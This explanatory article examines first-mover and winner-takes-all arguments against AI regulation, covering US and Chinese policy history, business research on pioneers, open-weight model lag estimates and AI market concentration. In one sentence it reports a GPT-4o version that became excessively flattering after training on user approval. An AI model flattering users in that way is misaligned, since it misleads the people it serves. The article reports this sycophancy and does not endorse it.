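# First-Mover and Winner-Takes-All Arguments Against AI Regulation

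## What the race argument says and which rules it is used against

The race argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) must be regulated lightly because whoever first builds the most capable systems will win a lasting or total advantage. Company executives, investors and politicians have used it since about 2017, mostly in the United States and mostly with China as the feared rival. In 2025 the White House based its AI policy on it.

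Proponents of the race argument say that several companies, and at least two countries, are competing to build increasingly capable AI. Whoever gets ahead will stay ahead, or will gain so much in the meantime that the others cannot recover. It takes time to write rules, follow them and check compliance, and a rival without such rules spends that time building. They conclude that a government that wants its own side to win should keep oversight to a minimum, at least while the outcome is open. Critics question each of these steps.

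The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the frontier developers that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have based it on the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and California's 2025 law SB 53 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk".

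### A market, an economy, or power

The prize in the race differs from speaker to speaker. In the narrowest version, a company must win a market. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, a 2018 news report, presents only this version. If Congress hampered facial recognition, two Chinese companies, SenseTime and Face++, might turn their "early advantage" into dominance of that branch of the industry. Taken alone, this gives the public little reason to worry. Facebook's shareholders lose if SenseTime sells the cameras, but showing that the country loses too requires a further argument.

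In the economic version of the argument, countries compete for prosperity and the right to set everyone else's technical standards. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by saying that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." Both statements are about size and adoption, not strictly about being first. A country could win in that sense with models released a few months late, if its customers waited for them. *AI's global race in the dark* (Axios, 2025) quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI linking the company's prize to the country's at an event in March 2025: "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world."

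The power version is about domination. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a hearing in Washington that whoever has the best models and infrastructure "will likely win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century," according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Sacks put it in military terms on his podcast, saying "The armies of the future are gonna be drones and robots," as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported.

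The strongest form of this version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). CISAC's *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, an essay on the website of a Stanford security centre, describes AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a critic, summarised the Washington view that whoever reaches AGI first can use it recursively to build still better AI. The lead would then grow until nobody could catch up. If this mechanism works, a few months might decide the race. But there is no agreed finish line, since, as Axios pointed out, no two companies or experts define "smart" the same way, for people or for machines.

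Evidence for one version of the argument may not support the others. Google's long dominance of internet search made the company very rich but did not give the United States military power over other countries. Someone who moves from a claim about market share to one about national survival needs separate evidence for the second claim.

### What AI oversight consists of

Oversight means the rules and reviews that let a public body learn about, put conditions on, or stop the building or use of an AI system. The race argument is about the time oversight takes, which differs from one form to another.

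A statute binds companies directly and lasts until a legislature changes it. An American executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, is weaker. It can put duties on private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. In a pre-release review, a government or an outside body examines a model before the public can use it. This is the form of rule that most plainly delays a developer, because the model cannot be released until the review is finished. A reporting duty lets the developer go ahead but requires it to tell the authorities something, such as the results of its safety tests or the details of an accident. It causes almost no delay if the company would have run those tests anyway.

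Environmental and planning permits affect AI even when they don't mention it, because frontier models run in data centres. These need land, water and a great deal of electricity, and a contested permit can delay construction for years. The last category is voluntary commitments, which companies can drop much more easily than they can escape a law. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would have their systems tested before release.

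| Form | Who can make it in the United States | Who can make it in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president for the whole country; a legislature and governor for each state | The Commission proposes; the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopt; member states legislate where EU law leaves room |
| Executive order | The president; governors for their own state's agencies | No close equivalent; the Commission can add detailed rules where a statute lets it |
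| Pre-release review | Congress can require it; the president and agencies can arrange it with developers who agree | Parliament and Council; the AI Act provides for checks on "high-risk" systems before sale, by the company or an approved outside body |
| Reporting duty | Congress or a state legislature; the president under a power that a statute already grants | Parliament and Council; developers of the largest models report to the Commission's AI Office |
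| Permits | Federal agencies on environmental matters; states and localities on land use | National, regional and local authorities, within EU environmental law |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at the government's invitation | Companies, for instance by signing the EU code of practice for general-purpose models |

### From Beijing's plan to "Winning the Race"

American fear of losing an AI race dates from July 20, 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. In DigiChina's English text, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the Council said it aimed "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI." A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from entering or succeeding early and that rivals cannot easily copy. The Council wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by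 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) highlighted the first-mover phrase within days. Soon after, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the country as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history."

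Other passages of the plan are hard to reconcile with the picture of a rival that races without rules. The State Council conceded that China lagged in basic theory, high-end chips and talent, and it called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It scheduled the first ethical norms and regulations, in some areas, for 2020, and AI laws and the capacity for security assessments for 2025. China's practice may differ from the plan, but at least on paper its government saw no contradiction between leading in AI and regulating it.

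Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made the argument to the US Senate on April 10, 2018, at a hearing about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to the Senate's record of the hearing, Zuckerberg accepted that companies should obtain "special consent" for face recognition, but said that Americans must still be able to innovate in that area, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors."

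*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI policy publication Transformer, treats this testimony as an early use of China to head off regulation. The exchange itself is milder, since Zuckerberg was arguing over how strict a rule should be. CNN's *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018) shows him telling another senator that his position "is not that there should be no regulation" and that Facebook would adopt Europe's consent rules for face recognition worldwide, whatever Congress did.

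By 2021 the race argument had appeared in an official American report. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a defence bill in 2018, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that its chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote, "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." In the executive summary of the commission's *Final Report*, the members wrote that advances in AI "confer significant first-mover advantages."

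Yet Schmidt and Work did not conclude from this, in that summary, that AI should be deregulated. They asked for non-defence research funding of $32 billion a year by 2026, skilled immigrants, chip factories and tighter export controls. They also wanted better testing of the government's own AI systems and stronger oversight of how agencies use them. Their case also has an unresolved tension, because they described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly," and a technology that spreads quickly to others is unlikely to give anyone a lasting lead.

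The Biden administration held the power version of the race argument and still imposed reporting duties on American developers. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips, a policy Transformer traces partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. A year later it issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make frontier developers report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

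President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong and inexpensive model. Sacks said R1 showed that the revocation was right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." He was defending the decision after the fact, since it can hardly have been a response to a model released the same day. Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He told his officials to identify all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of that policy. Agencies were to grant every available exemption until those changes could be made. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

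They published it on July 23, 2025, under the title "Winning the Race." The commission of 2021 had warned that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon"; the White House now wrote that America must win "just like we won the space race." The document sets policy goals and binds nobody by itself, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* told its clients. It is still the best single list of the rules against which an American government has turned the race argument:

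- Federal regulations: the budget office was to work with every agency to revise or repeal those that "unnecessarily hinder" AI.
- State AI laws: agencies were to weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they hand out AI-related money.
- Past enforcement: the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements were to come up for review.
- Environmental permits: data centres were to get new exclusions from environmental review, and perhaps a nationwide water permit that requires no notice before construction.

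In the same plan, the White House also said it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders at federally funded institutions. It justified the testing by saying that the dangers in American frontier models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future." If so, the American lead is short, which fits poorly with the plan's talk of dominance.

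Europeans make a mostly economic version of the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the European Commission's April 2025 plan to make the EU a global leader in AI. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (May 2026) lists European AI policy and the clash between US federal and state law among the factors that would decide the contest with China.

### Who makes the argument, and what they ask for

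Abiri, a law professor in China and a critic of the race argument, says its proponents think every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Some come close to this view. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the end of a "fear-based, over-regulatory vision" in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. But Abiri's description does not fit everyone who wants to win the race, and it does not quite fit the Action Plan.

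Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the clearest exception. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, so he wants strict controls on chip exports. His company also endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The CISAC essay urged Trump to stay ahead of China by building on Biden's work. For these people, a national lead and safety rules belong together, and the lead may even make the rules feasible.

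Nvidia, which sells the chips, also argues from the race but opposes export controls, calling them "misguided" and saying that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction," which leaves him with the economic version of the race argument and little reason to use the version about power. In its advice to the government on the Action Plan, OpenAI cited China as a reason for faster data-centre building, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

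Motives are harder to establish than demands. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer also repeats a story from *The New Yorker* about Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the story, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, and one official decided that it was "just being used as a sales pitch." Transformer has its own interests in this debate, since its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer does acknowledge that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

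## First-mover advantage: what being first is worth, and how long AI leads last

Business schools taught companies to be first long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the standard advice was that the first company in a new market would build market share, lock in customers and leave rivals to catch up, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed the research behind this advice. They wrote that a first mover's advantage can be in profit, market share or survival, and that it can arise in three ways.

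One source of first-mover advantage is technological leadership. A company that starts early learns to produce cheaply while a newcomer's costs are still high, or it wins a patent. This advantage lasts only as long as the company can keep the technology to itself. A pioneer can also capture scarce assets, such as the best sites or raw materials, before anyone else wants them. And it can benefit from switching costs. Customers who have trained their staff on a product lose time and money when they leave it, so a latecomer has to offer enough to make up for that. Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it and which mostly affect market concentration.

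Followers have advantages of their own. They can free-ride, since the pioneer has already paid to explain the product to buyers and to find out which technical approach works. In a later handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery cite research by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs, and that they duplicated 60 percent of these innovations within four years. Followers also face less uncertainty, because they can see what sold. When a new technology appears, a leader may hold back for fear of hurting sales of its existing products, while followers have no such sales to protect. The average time between the release of a major new product and the arrival of its first competitor has also fallen, from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to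 1986.

Lieberman and Montgomery advise suspicion of any first-mover advantage claimed without a plausible mechanism. By that standard, "whoever builds it first wins" is incomplete until the speaker explains what rivals will be unable to copy or buy.

### Why earlier studies overrated pioneers

Data from PIMS, a business database that many researchers used, seemed for a while to favour pioneers, which held an average market share of about 29 percent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found two main faults in that figure. The database covered only surviving businesses, so pioneers that had failed did not lower the average. It also relied on companies to classify themselves, and 52 percent of them claimed to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis wrote that the facts become less clear over time and that success adds to a company's legend.

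To avoid both faults, they studied the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to personal computers, relying where they could on articles and books written when each market was young. In 1967, for instance, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "pioneer in restaurant franchising," though a reader today would guess McDonald's. In each category they looked for the first firm to sell the product, whatever happened to that firm later.

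They had full figures for 36 categories, in which 47 percent of the pioneers had failed, meaning the original brand had disappeared from the market. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent with failures counted as zero, and 19 percent among survivors. Only 11 percent of pioneers still led their markets. The companies that led when a market began to grow quickly did much better, and only 8 percent of them failed, but they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. The leaders at the time of the study had entered an average of 20 years after the pioneer. In markets founded after the Second World War, these delays were shorter, at 5 and 11 years.

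One objection concerns how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower in copying machines, nine years behind 3M. Lieberman and Montgomery consider this a mistake, because Xerox was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection, arguing that if researchers may define markets that narrowly, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the theory. Testing a claim about being first in AI also requires specifying the market, because the first company to sell a chatbot need not be the first to sell a coding agent.

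Another reply is that market share differs from profit. Golder and Tellis conceded that some failed pioneers may have earned a good return before they left the market. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for their first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. In some markets, earlier entrants do have larger shares. Among money market funds, first movers had an average share of 29.2 percent, second movers 19.2 percent and third movers 5.7 percent. Golder and Tellis's 1993 sample is also small and consists mostly of consumer goods, although they chose two of its three parts in a way that favoured pioneers.

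Lieberman now says only that "being first is better in some circumstances," as he told UCLA Anderson Review. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded that pioneers do best where the market and its technology change slowly. A later study of European mobile operators supports this conclusion, finding that the pioneers of 2G networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when 3G arrived. AI developers release new generations of models within months of each other, so on this evidence AI is close to the worst setting for a lasting first-mover advantage.

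### Google's lead and OpenAI's

In 2017 Google published "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, built on the design and overtook Google. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson, law professors who criticize the race argument, use this as an example of how AI knowledge leaks. Golder and Tellis, however, distinguish the inventor from the first firm to sell. In their terms, Google was the inventor, and one could call OpenAI the pioneer of the market that followed. The case is therefore good evidence that inventing something does not secure the market for it, but weaker evidence that selling first also fails to secure it.

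OpenAI's own lead in reasoning models was short. These models work through a problem in a long intermediate text before they answer, and they do better with more computation at that stage. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would work, and OpenAI showed that it did when it released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked at scale and could move their people and chips to it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

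This is a nearly pure case of the follower's advantage of reduced uncertainty. But copying a breakthrough from scratch may take longer than four months, since DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea before September. In that case, the two companies partly invented it in parallel. Either way, OpenAI had the discovery to itself for only a few months.

### How a capability spreads

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, takes several routes in AI. The most open is publication. When a company describes its design and the training methods that worked, engineers elsewhere can write their own version. They still need chips and data, but they can skip many of the experiments that failed. A developer can go further and release a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it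 further. Meta did this with its Llama models, and DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on top of them. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up war rooms to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it requires neither a paper nor the weights. A developer writes many questions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, often through the same interface that paying customers use. The developer then collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. Learning from worked solutions is much cheaper than discovering them.

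Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson report the accusation and add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence, since the model could have learned this from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

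Moonshot denies that it depends on distillation, and attributes the leap in its Kimi K3 model to original changes in architecture. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Moonshot improved on K3 with K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This counts against the view that Chinese models advance by distillation alone, though it does not show that Moonshot used none. Distillation is also more useful for keeping up than for getting ahead, because a model can quickly approach a stronger one by imitating it, but cannot learn by imitation what the stronger model is unable to do.

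Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher may leave the code behind but still remember which of last year's ideas failed. Theft can transfer the most, because weights are files, and an intruder who copies them has the whole model without paying to train it. Arbel and Tokson consider the networked data centres of AI companies easier targets than the classified sites that hold nuclear secrets, and they mention at least one known breach in which proprietary data was lost. They conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too. That is plausible, but China could get advanced AI sooner without closing the gap, because the leader would keep advancing too.

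### How far behind the followers are

A capability lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leading AI system can do now. Nobody can observe that in advance, so researchers take a follower's model and find out when the leaders first had one as good. Most of them compare closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the results are also evidence about the race between countries.

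Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

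In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a measurement of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another from October. One of AISI's two methods was a set of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, in fields such as web exploitation and cryptography, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

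| Follower, compared with closed models | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American), December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
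| Open-weight models, cybersecurity, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of how long AI leads last. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and a follower that does so will look closer to the leaders than it is. Old benchmarks also become too easy to separate good models from the best ones, so SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the years since 2022 into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

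A single release can change the estimated lag by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses the Artificial Analysis index, estimates that the lag was widest, at 9.8 months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was narrowest one month later, in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

Direct comparisons of the two countries show a small gap. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance difference between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A difference in scores is hard to convert into time, however. A Mozilla report puts the lag for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial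 Analysis index when it came out, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All these comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the true American lead may be longer.

By AISI's measurements, the lag in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A model that trails by several months can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

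Both sides can cite a lead of about three months as evidence. If a review delayed the American leader by 30 days and nothing delayed Moonshot, the leader would lose about a third of Raschka's 93 days, and proponents of the race argument worry about this kind of loss. Abiri instead concludes that an advantage that disappears in months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. The two sides disagree about what a leader can do with three months, and self-improving AI could change the answer.

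### Which advantages could last

Switching costs, one of the mechanisms that Lieberman and Montgomery identified, look low in AI. Simon Willison, a programmer, tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it came out, using a command that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. A user like him can change suppliers with little more than a new web address and a model name. A company that has built its products around one model's behavior would have more to redo, but Arbel and Tokson report that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and choose by cost and convenience.

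Technological leadership may be worth more than the short lags suggest. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company that is always four months ahead can charge for those tasks first, even though each advance soon becomes common. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also train their models directly on feedback from users. Rivals could not easily match this even if the method were published, because they would need millions of customers of their own. If this kind of training proves important, the leading AI companies will have a private learning curve, which they have so far lacked.

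The strongest case for lasting leads comes from other technologies. Arbel and Tokson concede that leaders in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on computer chips, have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute this to industrial capacity, enormous capital investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, which engineers acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A chipmaker can buy a lithography machine without learning how to build one. An AI model is easier to copy because it is a file, and because competitors can pay to question it and use the answers to train a model that imitates it.

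Yet frontier AI depends on such industries. Its developers need advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, which are all scarce assets in Lieberman and Montgomery's sense, and running a very large training job takes some tacit skill. Arbel and Tokson think o1 made this matter less, because it moved the contest from computing power to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. They probably overstate the change, since reasoning models need chips for every answer they give. Even She, who is optimistic about Chinese AI, counts computing power and money among its handicaps.

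If the American lead is most durable in hardware, rules on chip exports, power supply and data centre construction affect it most. Requiring developers to report the safety tests of a finished model barely affects it.

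## Winner-takes-all markets: when one supplier ends up with everything

In a winner-takes-all market, the structure of the market gives one supplier, not necessarily the first, nearly all the sales or profit. Facebook was a latecomer to social networking, yet MySpace collapsed soon after Facebook entered, as Goldstein and Salib note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). In other markets, a pioneer can survive for decades without dominating. The surviving pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample had an average market share of 19 percent. The race argument often needs to show both that there will be only one winner and that the winner will be whoever arrives first.

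### Why some markets tip

A market tips when a product's small lead helps it attract more users, until it has nearly all of them. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, name four forces that had this effect among digital platforms in the 2000s: economies of scale and scope, network effects, learning from users' data, and users' reluctance to switch. They treat all four as forms of increasing returns, meaning that success makes further success easier. The economist Brian Arthur, who developed this theory in the 1980s, showed that increasing returns can let small early accidents decide which technology wins, and that the winner may be the worse one.

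Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Economies of scale lower a company's average cost as it sells more. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to develop a product and one cent to supply each unit. If it sells 100 billion units, its average cost is two cents. A rival that spends the same on development but sells 10 billion units has an average cost of eleven cents, so the larger company can set a price that drives the smaller one out of business. Data can have a similar effect when a company uses data from its users to improve a popular service, which then attracts more users.

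A small example shows when a network effect is strong enough to tip a market. Two messaging apps, A and B, compete for 100 users, who arrive one at a time. Each new arrival is equally likely to prefer A or B, and gives the preferred app 10 points for quality and the other 6. Each app also gets a bonus of *b* points for every user it already has. The new arrival picks the app with the higher total:

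total = own quality rating + *b* × number of existing users

Let *b* be 1 point, and suppose that A happens to lead by 12 users to 7. Someone who prefers B now scores A at 6 + 12 = 18 and B at 10 + 7 = 17, and so joins A. This widens A's lead, so everyone who arrives later also joins A, whatever they prefer, and A finishes with 93 users to B's 7. If B had been the first to get five users ahead, it would have won in the same way, though neither app is better. There is about a 99 percent chance that one of them gets five users ahead at some point.

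If *b* is instead 0.01, even a lead of 99 users is worth less than one point, which can't outweigh a four-point difference in taste. Everyone joins the app they prefer, and the market splits roughly in half. The outcome depends on the size of the bonus compared with how much users' tastes differ.

The bonus also determines what a newcomer must offer. In the market that tipped to A, a third app would need a quality rating above 99 to attract even a user who dislikes A, while in the evenly split market a rating of 11 would be enough. Facebook overcame MySpace's lead partly because people care about their own friends, not the total number of users. It started with college students, who could bring their whole circle with them. Goldstein and Salib add that rival networks can enter when it is easy to switch and inexpensive to start up, and that people can use several networks at once.

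### Do AI models have these features?

Direct network effects are weak in AI. Korinek and Vipra point out that one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. This could change if chatbots become platforms for other companies' software, since more users would attract more developers, whose software would then attract more users. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November 2023, when it let outsiders build custom versions of ChatGPT, and they built more than a hundred thousand of them within a year.

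High fixed costs are a more serious reason to expect concentration. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. AI seems to fit this definition because a second company must train its own model before it can answer any questions. Tejas Narechania, a law professor, has argued that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, and he and Ganesh Sitaraman develop this view in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

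Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, reply that training costs must be compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running OpenAI's models for its users at around $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, the market could pay for several training runs. Yet frontier developers were losing money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. A company that must replace its best model every few months can't stop investing in research, so much of that spending is also a fixed cost of staying in the market.

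Korinek and Vipra leave open whether one supplier will take the whole market. They report that spending on computation for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and if costs keep rising faster than revenue, the market will support fewer and fewer companies. So far, the number of capable developers has grown. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as having a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Goldstein and Salib count about four companies at the frontier in 2026. A new company with enough money can evidently still reach the frontier, but few have that much.

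Entry is much cheaper just behind the frontier. DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on the final training run of V3, which was better than GPT-4, a model that cost OpenAI more than $100 million. The DeepSeek figure excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They write that railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

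Both pairs of researchers doubt that users' data matters much. Reasoning models improve mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers need well-designed problems for this, not millions of customers. Too much training on users' approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib admit that users' data could matter again as AI learns jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

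Korinek and Vipra add another source of increasing returns that digital platforms did not have, which is AI that helps build better AI. They think this mechanism, which also underlies the AGI version of the race argument, could give one company the whole market, provided that progress does not become too difficult. The advantage depends on a laboratory's internal models, so market shares and prices would not reveal it in time.

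### Shares, switching and prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best academic evidence on how businesses use AI. It studies Microsoft's cloud service Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. It measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

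On OpenRouter, the lead changed hands repeatedly during 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 percent early in the year. Google overtook it and reached just over 40 percent by mid-year, and in late August xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. The ten most popular models in December had about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. The number of companies and groups supplying models rose from 43 to 85 over the year. Nearly all the newcomers offered open models, while the number of closed developers stayed at ten from April.

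Concentration was much higher within particular uses than across all uses together, because different developers led in different fields. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. In translation, the index was close to 8,000, about what two firms with 89 and 11 percent of the market would produce. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000.

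Despite a near-monopoly in translation, users paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens, among the lowest prices of any category. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, warns against inferring market power from concentration alone, because an efficient firm may have won more customers and measured concentration depends on how the market is defined.

Customers switch suppliers less than these changes in market share suggest. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's models lost little. On Azure, the share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75 percent in mid-2023 to just over 50 percent two years later. But most firms that used several models still did over 90 percent of their work with one of them. Demirer and colleagues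 think these firms were mostly experimenting.

Business surveys show a similar pattern. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11 percent of corporate teams changed provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of corporate spending fell from 50 to 27 percent, and Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

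Market shares can move a lot even when few customers leave, probably because the market is growing rapidly. Much of the new demand goes to whichever model is best or cheapest at the time, while older customers stay where they are. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter, also reports that users tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem well. If growth slows, the leaders could become harder to displace.

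Prices fell fast for any fixed level of ability. Within two years, a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much to use. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. Open models cost almost 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet closed models handled most of the tokens. Users evidently value something the scores don't measure, such as reliability, privacy or a familiar name, and this gives closed developers some power over price.

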